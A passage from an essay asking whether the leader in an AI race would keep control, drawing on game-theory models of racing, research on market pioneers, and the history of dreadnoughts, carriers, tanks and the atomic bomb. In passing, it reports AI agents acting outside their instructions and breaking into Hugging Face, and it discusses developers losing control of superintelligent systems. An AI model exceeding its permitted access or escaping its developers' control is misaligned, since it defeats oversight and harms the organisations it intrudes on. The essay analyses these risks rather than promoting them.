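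The most serious objection is that the leader may not be able to control its own AI. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that the leader would probably need a very rapid leap to get out of its rivals' reach, which would give engineers the least time to learn how to control the system. Developers already have some trouble controlling far weaker systems, as when OpenAI's agents acted outside their instructions in July 2026. An intelligence explosion is the best answer to the diffusion argument, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that machines a state can't control don't give it a decisive advantage.

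Together, the two sceptical arguments imply that the leader must outrun its rivals while progress stays slow enough to govern. If progress is slow, rivals see the danger coming and have time to copy the leader. If it is fast, the leader may outrun them but lose control of its own AI. No one has shown that the leader cannot both stay ahead and keep control. A developer that had already learned to control far more capable systems could do so, but a race makes that preparation less likely.

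Even if a country wins the race, most of its people might have less control than before. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overpower foreign states would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. If the project were run quickly and in secret, the public would also have little say in who those people were. One company's managers or one part of the security services could end up deciding how AI turns out, even when American officials say that "America" will decide.

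### When racing pays

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use game theory to study when rational competitors would take these risks. They model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI, each able to get ahead by skimping on safety. They find that adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill in deciding who wins.

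They also find that information can make things worse. Suppose a team is two weeks behind and could save three weeks by skipping a safety test. If it can't see its rivals' progress, it has to guess whether skipping the test would change the result. If it can, it knows that skipping the test would put it in front, and the leading team can make the same calculation. This is a problem for plans that depend on countries monitoring each other, though monitoring can also reassure a leader that nobody is close.

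Three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when a government would have any reason to hold back. In their model two equally matched countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The country that builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both also pay a cost c, which stands for disasters such as war or loss of control. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than half. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the other country does, if

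(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose first place is worth 100 to a country, second place is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a one-in-four chance of winning. Before counting any shared harm, a country expects to gain 20 by being the only one to accelerate. If acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by 10, both accelerate and expect 50 each, although they would have expected 60 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If acceleration lowers both payoffs by 30, a country that breaks away from mutual restraint expects only 50, so restraint can hold. But each would still accelerate if it thought the other was going to.

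The formula shows how diffusion could reduce the incentive to race. If the loser can copy the winner so well that second place is worth 80, the left side falls to 5, which is below even the smaller cost of 10, so restraint is worthwhile. People who exaggerate what the winner gets may therefore help cause the race they describe. When Abraham and colleagues extend the game over many rounds, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because the ordinary profits from steady development matter less compared with the final prize.

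Katzke and Futerman think restraint can already hold in the current situation, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The RAND model with a cost of 30 is also a trust dilemma, but there the chance must be more than two in three. These models help show what the answer depends on, but because their numbers are invented, they can't show that cooperation would be easy.

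### Why a bigger disaster may not stop the race

The finance scholar David Tan argues that the threat of a disaster, however large, would not frighten everyone into waiting. In his model (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), each of two players decides whether to release AGI first or let the other do it, and the winner takes everything. The AGI is worth V, costs I to build, and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, each player suffers damage D.

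The player who goes first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, while the player who waits expects −(1 − π)D, because a catastrophe hurts both of them. The expected damage cancels out when a player compares the two options, so going first is better by πV − I. With V = 100, I = 20 and π = 0.8, that is 60, whether D is 200 or 2,000.

The players may therefore release an AI that they expect to harm them. When D is 200, each player prefers to go first if the AGI is worth more than 25, but the winner expects to come out ahead only if it is worth more than 75. Between 25 and 75, a player goes first even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by waiting. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If both players' losses are counted, release is worthwhile only when the AGI is worth more than 125.

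The incentive grows if each player thinks it is the safer one. The advantage of going first is then

πself·V − I + D(πself − πrival)

Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60% chance. With the same values and D at 200, the advantage of going first is 80 − 20 + 40 = 100, compared with 60 when it rates both at 80%. Tan calls the extra 40 the saviour premium. This premium grows as the disaster gets worse, so the people who worry most about AI can have the strongest reason to hurry. In this example, the developer would go first even if the AGI were worth nothing, to stop its rival from releasing a more dangerous one.

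Tan sees this reasoning in what the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have said about why they compete. Each rival can reason the same way about the others, and they can't all be the safest. A developer may be right that it is the safest, but it also has the most to gain from believing so.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other still releases its AI just as soon. If waiting led both to spend another year on safety, the size of the disaster would matter again. It matters in the RAND model because the harm arises only if somebody accelerates. Tan attributes the difference to the RAND model covering countries deciding whether to start a race, while his covers a race already under way. If so, whether a larger danger makes people careful would depend on how committed their rivals already are.

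Tan also infers that a serious but survivable accident would not slow the race unless it changed what the players stand to gain or lose. The accident might even speed up the race if each side concluded that the other was the dangerous one.

### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a selfish state would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. (Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition.) They assume that a state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins by racing and no chance if it wins after pausing. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, so 1 means the two are equal in size.

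For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Circumstances | Each pauses if the other does | Each pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they either both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, both pause even if they don't trust each other. Uncertainty encourages pausing because a state that isn't sure a sprint would win has less reason to risk one.

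When one state has a long lead, the leader can become more careful and the follower more reckless. Under the conditions in the top row, a leader with an 88% chance of winning if both states act alike would pause on its own once it thought the catastrophe was 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower would keep racing, even if the leader had stopped, until it thought the catastrophe was more than 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

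Human extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If governments race anyway, Roussel and colleagues can explain it, because in their model the choice depends on how bad governments believe the catastrophe would be. Governments might also think 15% is far too high. The model therefore treats a dispute about incentives as a dispute about beliefs, which evidence could change.

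Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, and cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. But President Trump rescinded that order among his first acts in 2025, so the order is poor evidence of a lasting trend. In their model, a state that pauses can still win later with a safe system, so their "moratorium" is milder than the word suggests.

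### How supporters of racing reply

The strongest reply is that a careless rival may win instead. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, despite the risk to humanity. The logic is sound, but nobody can measure either probability, and the example treats China's choice as fixed.

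Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races convinces its rivals that they must race too, and that one that holds back makes its rivals more likely to do the same. Their argument needs this claim because of how they score the outcomes. After counting the dangers, they give each side 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. On those scores, a country never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races. Restraint comes out ahead only if it influences the rival or brings other benefits, such as shared safety research. They decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, which is the situation many supporters of racing believe they are in.

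Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, citing its public statements and the absence of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They add that the United States has loosened its own controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were in a race. In 2025, however, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But a Chinese company can pursue superintelligence without its government having decided to race, and a secret government programme would leave few public signs.

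Supporters of racing also reply, as Bostrom and Aschenbrenner do, that a lead of months may be enough if AI improves explosively. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough. If AI capability were numbered in levels, they suggest, dominance might require reaching level 30 while rivals are still at level 15. They concede that AI that keeps finding better training methods could open up a gap that large. In that case, their objection is about controlling the AI, since an explosion that fast is also the hardest to supervise.

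Aschenbrenner replies that a leader who is comfortably ahead can use some of that lead to solve the control problem. Rendall and colleagues say this assumes a great deal. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war and then persuade or disarm Beijing. Its government would also have to care about safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The Roussel model gives Aschenbrenner some support, since its front-runner becomes more willing to pause. But a model can't settle whether real leaders would use their lead to be cautious.

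### Where the four views part

People who expect the leader to dominate and people who expect rivals to catch up disagree mainly about whether the leader's discoveries will build on one another faster than they leak. But even if rivals catch up in ideas, the leader could keep its advantage in computing power.

People who expect the leader to dominate disagree with the critics of racing about whether a developer can control the AI it builds, because their view assumes that it can. The view that rivals will catch up doesn't depend on this assumption, since rivals can copy a dangerous system as easily as a safe one.

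Supporters of a race to the top and critics of racing agree that rivals respond to what the leader does, which Tan's model leaves out. Anthropic hopes rivals will copy its safeguards, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear they will copy its haste. If a company releases a better model every few months and also publishes a careful safety policy, its competitors can copy both, but they are usually under more pressure to match the new model.

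The two sceptical views also concern different kinds of control. A rival that catches up ends the leader's technical advantage, but it may still follow the leader's rules or use its designs. DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, so a follower's model can show traces of the leader's work even as the follower catches up. A developer that loses control of its own AI is worse off, because it can't rely on its technical lead to determine any outcome.

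## Do pioneers in markets keep their lead?

Whether rivals catch up is easier to check in ordinary markets than in AI, because there are many of them and some are over a century old. Business researchers have tried to work out who came first in products from sewing machines to ulcer drugs. In the 1980s, most of them thought that going first was an advantage. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) then looked for pioneers that had disappeared.

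### The evidence for going first

Much of the early evidence came from PIMS, a database of companies' survey answers about their own businesses. William Robinson and Claes Fornell used it in 1985 to compare makers of consumer goods. On average, pioneers had 29% of their market, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%. In *First to Market, First to Fail?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Tellis and Golder report that more than 70% of the market leaders in the database were pioneers.

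*Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (1986), by Glen Urban and three co-authors, found the same pattern in different data, covering 82 brands in 24 categories of consumer products. Brands that entered later had smaller market shares, even after the researchers adjusted for advertising and for how well each product suited its buyers. They tested the result by predicting the shares of 47 more brands, and the predictions held up.

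A short formula describes the pattern:

s_r = s₁ · r^(−θ)

Here s₁ is the pioneer's share, s_r is the share of the brand that entered in position r, and θ (theta) is the size of the penalty for entering late. If θ is 0.5, the second brand gets 1/√2 of the pioneer's share, or 71%, and the third gets 1/√3, or 58%. If those three brands make up the whole market, the pioneer has 44%, the second brand 31% and the third 25%. A fourth brand would reduce the pioneer's share to 36%. Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban report in *Order of Market Entry* (1995) that a θ of 0.5 roughly fits packaged consumer goods and prescription ulcer drugs.

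In this formula, the pioneer's share shrinks as more brands enter, but no later brand passes it. The formula therefore doesn't fit markets where a follower takes the lead.

People also pointed to famous brands as evidence that pioneers keep their lead. In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* looked up the brands that had led 25 product categories in 1923 and found that 19 of them, including Kodak, Gillette and Wrigley, were still in first place.

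### Looking for the pioneers that disappeared

None of those three brands was the first of its kind. According to Golder and Tellis, a company called Star sold safety razors 27 years before Gillette, and Wrigley entered the chewing gum market 21 years after the pioneer. Few people remember the earlier firms, and a survey of existing companies can't reach the ones that closed.

Suppose ten markets each had a pioneer. Five of the pioneers failed, and the other five now each have 20% of their market. The average pioneer's share is 10%, because the failures count as zero. A researcher who surveys only companies still in business finds five pioneers with an average share of 20% and concludes, because of survivorship bias, that pioneers never fail. The error grows if, in each of the five markets where the pioneer failed, a successful follower with a 30% share now considers itself the pioneer. The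 survey then finds ten pioneers with an average share of 25% and no failures.

The PIMS survey counted a business as a pioneer if it described itself as "one of the pioneers" in its market. Of the businesses in the database, 52% did, including some that competed directly with each other. The employee who answered the survey might not have known who was selling the product decades earlier.

Golder and Tellis instead traced about 500 brands in 50 categories through 450 articles and 125 books, looking for accounts written when each market was new. Such accounts can name surprising pioneers. In the 1960s, the magazine *Financial World* praised Howard Johnson's as the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the owner of the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants.

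They defined the market pioneer as the first firm to sell the product, which may not be the inventor or the builder of the first working model. In mainframe computers, the University of Pennsylvania built the first working machine, Remington Rand made the first sale in 1951, and IBM entered two years later and dominated the market by 1955.

The study's averages come from 36 of its 50 categories. In the other 14, such as soap and flour, the product was too old for its pioneer to be identified. The study compares the pioneers in the 36 categories with the early leaders, the firms that had the largest market share when sales first began to grow quickly.

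| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market around 1990 | 11% | 53% |

A pioneer counted as a failure if its brand was no longer on sale in that category. The surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, so leaving out the failures accounts for about half of the gap between 10% and the roughly 30% in the earlier studies. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to surveys that mistook later entrants for pioneers.

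Their choice of categories, if anything, favoured pioneers. They took twelve from the *Advertising Age* list of long-lasting leaders and chose another seven because each had a widely acknowledged pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid. The true pioneer still led in only two of those seven, telephones and cola.

Pioneers did worse where technology changed faster. Two-thirds of pioneers in durable goods, such as video recorders and dishwashers, failed, compared with 28% in goods such as detergent and soft drinks. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years, often while sales were still tiny.

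The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war categories. Golder and Tellis think these firms succeeded because they saw the chance of a mass market and spent heavily to build it. Their spending may have started the market's rapid growth.

Golder and Tellis identified pioneers by when they entered the market and early leaders by how well they were already doing. Choosing to enter later doesn't make a company an early leader, and most firms that enter a market late never lead it, so the table shouldn't be read as advice to wait.

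### Do followers fail more often?

A 47% failure rate means little without a figure for ordinary followers. Robinson and Min supplied one in 2002. They used old editions of the *Thomas Register*, a yearly directory of American manufacturers, which still list firms that later failed. They compared 167 pioneers of industrial products with the 267 firms that entered next. After ten years, 66% of the pioneers were still in the market, against 48% of the early followers.

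Part of the difference comes from the time before followers arrived, when the pioneers had no competitors. When Robinson and Min measured survival only from the year the first follower entered, the pioneers' advantage in ten-year survival fell from 18 percentage points to 7. They also found that a follower's chances were best if it waited about two years. By then it could learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and the pioneer had not yet become too strong.

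Their method makes pioneering look safer than it is. They found new markets by comparing editions ten or twenty years apart, so they missed markets that opened and closed between editions, along with the pioneers in them. The directory also divides products finely. It lists 128 kinds of light, and the first firm to sell another kind takes less risk than the first firm to sell a computer.

*Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation that Robinson supervised at Purdue University, separates improvements to existing products from really new ones. Among the improvements, 184 pioneers had better survival rates than 298 early followers, but among the really new products, 55 pioneers did no better than 101 early followers. Advanced AI would surely belong with the really new products, so the higher survival rate that Robinson and Min found for pioneers is a poor guide to it.

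Pioneers look better when measured by market share. A study cited by Lieberman and Montgomery found that even among money market funds, which any competitor can copy, the first fund of its type had an average share of 29%, the second 19% and the third under 6%. Huff and Robinson's *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (1994) found that, in 34 categories of everyday consumer goods, a longer head start gave the pioneer a larger advantage, but second entrants closed the gap after more than two decades.

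The evidence on profits is less favourable to pioneers. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years but less profitable after that, because their costs were higher. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon had earlier compared research methods and found that studies using market share were far more likely to favour pioneers. The advantage vanished when they excluded those studies and some that used other doubtful methods. A firm that starts with the whole market has a good chance of keeping a large share, whether or not that share is profitable.

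Followers also arrive much sooner than they used to. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort studied 46 major innovations and found that the first competitor took nearly 33 years to appear for products introduced at the start of the twentieth century, but only 3.4 years for those introduced between 1967 and 1986. In AI, DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first.

### Who counts as first

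Golder and Tellis classed Xerox as a latecomer because 3M had sold a copying machine nine years earlier. But 3M's machine needed special paper, and Lieberman and Montgomery maintain that plain-paper copiers were a separate market. If so, pioneers led five of the 36 categories (14%) instead of four (11%).

One case hardly changes the total, but people could argue in the same way about many others. Golder and Tellis argued that if researchers may divide markets as finely as they like, every successful company becomes the pioneer of something, and no evidence could ever show that pioneers fail. This is a good point, but a researcher who defines markets broadly enough can also turn any pioneer into a follower. For example, the first company to sell a copying machine becomes a follower if the market includes every way of copying documents, because people were copying them long before.

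Even the dates when pioneers entered their markets are uncertain. In 1993 Golder and Tellis listed Chux, the first disposable nappy, as entering the market in 1950. Their 1996 article cites a magazine piece about Chux from 1935. Chux lost to Pampers either way, but the correction adds 15 years to the time between the pioneer's entry and the eventual winner's.

A deeper problem is that companies choose whether to go first. A company with excellent engineers may be more likely both to pioneer a market and to do well in it, and it might have done just as well by entering second. When Robinson and Fornell adjusted for product quality, price and advertising, the advantage of pioneering disappeared. That could mean that good companies tend to go first, or that going first helps a company make a better product, in which case the adjustment removed part of the effect they were looking for. To separate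 the two explanations, researchers would need to know how the same company would have done if it had waited.

Lieberman, who has followed this research for forty years, thinks some of its questions may have no answer. But he told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well." He still thinks a small start-up has little choice but to pioneer a market, or at least a niche within one, while a giant company should usually aim to be a fast follower.

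### How followers overtake a pioneer

A follower can overtake a pioneer by selling much the same product better. Maxwell House introduced the first freeze-dried coffee, Maxim, but Nestlé overtook it with Taster's Choice by finding a more attractive position in the same market. A follower can also win by changing the product. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) uses sales of 13 brands in two categories of prescription drugs to study how such followers win.

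Shankar and his co-authors divided each brand's sales into first-time purchases and repeat purchases. Repeat purchases matter because a brand that keeps fewer customers has to find more new ones to match its rival. For example, if 10,000 patients have tried each of two drugs, and 60% return to the first but 40% return to the second, the second drug needs 2,000 new patients to match the first. They also measured how the spread of each brand affected the growth of the others and how much each brand gained from its marketing.

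The innovative latecomers grew faster than the pioneers and had more repeat purchases. As they spread, they slowed the pioneer's growth and made its marketing less effective, but the pioneer's spread did not affect them in these ways. Latecomers that offered nothing new did worse than the pioneer on nearly every measure. In these markets, pioneers had an advantage over imitators, but an innovative product could overcome it. Shankar and colleagues deliberately chose markets in which an innovative latecomer had won, so they can explain how this happens but not how often.

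A follower can win mainly through manufacturing and marketing, as happened with video recorders. Ampex built the first working machine in 1956 and was first to market, in 1963. RCA and the Japanese company Matsushita entered in 1977 and became the leaders. Matsushita usually let Sony innovate and then competed on production and sales.

Google entered the search engine market several years after the pioneers and the first wave of followers, and came to dominate it with better technology. It didn't exist in the mid-1990s, so a company that judged the market then by who was there first would have overlooked the eventual winner.

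Amazon, founded in 1994 as an internet bookseller, is a pioneer that has kept its lead by investing heavily in technology, warehouses and partnerships. It then used these to enter other kinds of online retailing where it was not first, so some of its later success came as a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery think pioneers generally have to keep earning their advantage in this way.

Whether a pioneer can do so depends partly on how fast things change around it. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla proposed in 2005 that two speeds matter, that of the technology and that of the market. As Lieberman and Montgomery summarise it, their scheme has four combinations:

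| | Market changes slowly | Market changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | Scotch tape: the advantage can last | Sewing machines: it can last if the pioneer is able to serve new kinds of customers |
| **Technology changes fast** | Digital cameras: an advantage is unlikely, even at first | Personal computers: perhaps a quick profit, but little that lasts |

Sewing machines are an awkward example because Singer, the eventual leader, entered two years after four other firms, by Golder and Tellis's dating. The terms "fast" and "slow" are also loose. But later evidence supports the scheme. When European mobile networks moved from second-generation (2G) to third-generation (3G) technology, the 2G pioneers lost their advantages in both market share and profit.

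A leader can sometimes keep its lead when a new generation of technology arrives, as Samsung did in memory chips. It entered the business as a follower, built up its skills at great expense and then became first with each new generation of chips. Each time, it had little competition for a while and could charge high prices, and it spent the profits on being first again. This is the closest thing in the market research to the feedback that Sytsma models for AI. It required that Samsung already be in the lead, that engineers could foresee the next step, and that profits were large enough to pay for that step.

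### ChatGPT and its followers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months (Bouchoucha, 2026, *In AI, the First Mover Doesn’t Always Win*). This looked like a perfect example of the advantage of going first.

By Golder and Tellis's definitions, though, OpenAI may not have been the pioneer. Google's researchers published the transformer five years before ChatGPT came out, which makes Google an inventor. Companies had been offering chatbots for years, and Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011. If the market is assistants that people can talk to, ChatGPT resembles an early leader, because it arrived after others and started the rapid growth. If the market is general-purpose assistants built on large language models, OpenAI has a much better claim to have pioneered it. Golder and Tellis's averages would give OpenAI a long-run chance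 of leading of about one in two as an early leader and one in nine as a pioneer, so any prediction based on this research depends on how the market is defined.

It is also too early to tell whether OpenAI will keep its lead. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, and half of the post-war pioneers in Golder and Tellis's study led for at least five years. Many pioneers that later lost their markets were still leading at ChatGPT's age. OpenAI has already lost its lead in model quality, since Anthropic and Google now make models that compete with its best.

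Which company is ahead could depend on whether we measure users or revenue. An assistant that millions of people use for free may earn less than a programming tool that a few thousand companies pay for. OpenAI could keep the most users while a rival earned more, or the reverse. The findings on pioneers' market share conflicted with those on their profit for much the same reason.

Suarez and Lanzolla's conditions are not promising for OpenAI, because both the technology and the market are changing fast, as they were in personal computers. Google also has an established business with the means to reach a mass market quickly, which Lieberman and Montgomery recommend for a fast follower. It can put its assistant into a search engine and phones that people already use.

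Network effects could help OpenAI. According to *First in, First out?* (2004), stronger network effects go with longer survival for pioneers whose products are radical or technologically intense, and a large pioneer benefits more than a small one. But one person's conversation with an assistant doesn't obviously get better when a neighbour uses the same one, which is one reason to share Arbel and Tokson's doubts about network effects in AI. Switching costs may matter more, because an assistant that remembers years of a user's conversations is harder to leave than one that starts afresh each time.

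Bouchoucha thinks products built for a particular purpose are already overtaking the early leaders in AI. He wrote this on the website of a networking equipment company with its own products to promote, so his view is weak evidence. But the pattern he describes would fit the research, in which followers do best when they offer something new.

### From market share to control

A pioneer can keep its market and still gain little from it. RCA pioneered colour television and still sold the most sets around 1990, but by then General Electric had sold the business to a French company because it made too little money. Bell came to dominate the telephone market only after it settled a patent dispute by agreeing to pay Western Union 20% of its revenue for 17 years.

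Market share can help an AI developer keep a technical lead, because customers' money buys chips and pays researchers. It may also help the developer influence the rules. Lawmakers and competitors are more likely to notice the safety practices of a company with a huge audience than those of a small one. The outcome depends on how the developer uses this money and influence. It could spend the money on advertising, or use its influence to argue for weaker rules.

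A developer could also gain control without any customers, by keeping its best model to itself and using it to speed up its own research. If Bostrom is right about self-improvement, that company might pull far ahead while its market share stayed the same or fell. The most popular assistant might run on a cheaper model well behind the best one.

Success with customers also doesn't make an AI system easier to control. OpenAI had one of the fastest product launches in history, but its agents broke into Hugging Face less than four years later.

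The companies in these studies competed under laws that stopped leaders from sabotaging rivals' factories or forbidding rivals to enter the market. Followers caught up partly because pioneers had to let them try. A government that led in AI might not feel bound in the same way, and we can't tell from companies that sold razors and video recorders how much difference that would make.

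## Do first movers in weapons keep control?

If moving first ever gives lasting control, it should do so with weapons, because a state with a new weapon can threaten anyone who tries to build the same one.

### What decides how fast a weapon spreads

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that cost and upheaval inside the armed forces slow the spread of new ways of fighting. An innovation costs more if each ship or missile is expensive, and less if civilian industry already makes the parts. It causes more upheaval if it needs new training, new kinds of recruits or a different idea of what the force is for, or if it threatens the officers who run the force, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory, because the spread depends on how much cost and upheaval a state can bear.

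The theory implies what affects how long a first mover's advantage lasts, though it doesn't give a number of years. Rivals will soon copy an innovation that is cheap and fits their existing habits. If it is expensive but fits those habits, rich rivals will copy it as soon as they can build it, and poor ones may never do so. The first mover then loses its advantage over its main competitor but keeps it over everyone else. If it is cheap but disruptive, large and successful forces may be the slowest to adopt it, and smaller, nimbler ones gain. If it is both expensive and disruptive, few states ever master it. The advantage then lasts longest, but it goes to whoever reorganises first, who may not be the inventor.

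Horowitz's example of a cheap but disruptive innovation is suicide bombing. Older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Andrea and Mauro Gilli dispute the statistics behind this case. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, they reported that the results no longer supported the theory once they had corrected problems in the research design. They accept that organisational obstacles matter for other innovations, including drones.

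States that can't copy a weapon can find a way to counter it, join an alliance or move towards neutrality, according to Horowitz's dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*. A first mover can therefore lose its advantage without anyone copying its weapon.

### The dreadnought

Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. It had steam turbines and a main battery of only heavy guns, which gave it the firepower of two or three older battleships. It was expensive, but adopting it required little reorganisation, because navies already had crews and dockyards for battleships, and admirals who believed in them. On Horowitz's theory, rich rivals should have copied it quickly.

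Germany commissioned its first dreadnought, *Nassau*, less than three years after Britain. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) estimates that Germany needed three to five years to match the British design, despite its own mistakes. The German navy knew of the idea by 1903 but kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the building programme, obstructed turbine research and resisted more expensive ships, which might have lost him political support. Once he changed his policy, German industry caught up quickly. By 1911 several German companies were making modern turbines, and six inches of Krupp's armour plate gave about as much protection as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells hit their targets, compared with 2.3% of German shells.

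The *Dreadnought* also made Britain's own older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of these than anyone else. Horowitz thinks this helped Germany, which had fewer old ships to lose. Yet Britain kept command of the sea. It had 28 dreadnoughts at Jutland to Germany's 16, partly because Germany also had to pay for an army that could fight France and Russia. Britain lost its lead in design within about five years but kept its lead in numbers, thanks to money and shipyards it had before 1906.

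### Carriers and tanks

Britain also invented the aircraft carrier, in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and it first saw the carrier as a way to provide them with spotter planes. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) describes how the Japanese and American navies turned it into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. In December 1941, six Japanese carriers sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor. Six months later, at Midway, American carrier aircraft sank four of the six. The Royal Navy also used carriers to attack, and in November 1940, 21 aircraft from one of them crippled three Italian battleships at Taranto. But it never attacked on the Japanese or American scale in the first years of the war.

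Carriers are both expensive and disruptive, and the American advantage in them has lasted for about eighty years, the longest in any of these cases. The United States was a follower in carriers, not the first mover. Most other navies have given up trying to match it and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Gady, in his 2019 interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, puts the price of a long-range anti-ship missile at between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, while the newest American carrier costs more than $13 billion. Even a lead that nobody can copy may become less useful if rivals can threaten the weapon cheaply.

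The tank has a similar history. Britain first used tanks on the Somme in September 1916, and the 1919 peace treaty banned Germany from owning any. In May 1940 Germany attacked France with about 2,500 tanks, fewer than the French and British had between them, and many French tanks had thicker armour. But Germany grouped its tanks in divisions with motorised infantry and artillery, equipped them with radios and supported them from the air, while France spread many of its tanks among slower infantry units. France asked for an armistice within six weeks.

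Horowitz considers this combination the military innovation, and the 1916 tank only a machine that made it possible. Germany didn't keep its advantage for long either. The Soviet Union and the United States learned to fight in much the same way and built far more tanks.

An inventor may fall behind because its old methods still work. A navy that already rules the sea is hard to persuade to demote its battleships, while a defeated army has less reason to defend its old methods. These two cases can't show how often inventors fall behind. Historians remember them partly because the inventor lost its advantage, and a full count would also include inventions that their first owners used well.

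### Four years alone with the bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city. Those years are therefore a good test of whether a technical lead is enough to decide how a technology turns out.

The theory helps explain why the monopoly was short. Building a bomb took enormous sums, but using it required little reorganisation, since air forces already had bombers. Horowitz adds that even a crude nuclear weapon is immensely powerful. Unlike a navy with slightly worse battleships, which may lose every battle, a country with a slightly worse atomic bomb can still destroy a city. The Soviet Union therefore only needed a bomb that worked, even if it was worse than the American ones. Stalin began a crash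 programme in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and his spies had already obtained secrets from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

American officials knew the monopoly would end, and they tried to trade it for a permanent system of control. In January 1946 the government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led its panel of advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of their report. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes their proposal for an international authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine, oversee all nuclear research and production plants, inspect countries for secret programmes and license peaceful uses. Oppenheimer didn't think secrecy could work for long. But nobody could make a bomb without uranium,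 however much they knew, and experts in 1946 believed good ore was rare enough to control.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. The report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" penalties for any country that broke the rules, and no member of the Security Council would be able to veto the penalties. The United States would begin to destroy its own bombs only after the system was in place.

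Baruch presented this plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would first ban and give up nuclear weapons, and only then would they discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm without any way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret.

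The UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals at the end of December, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority was not enough, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

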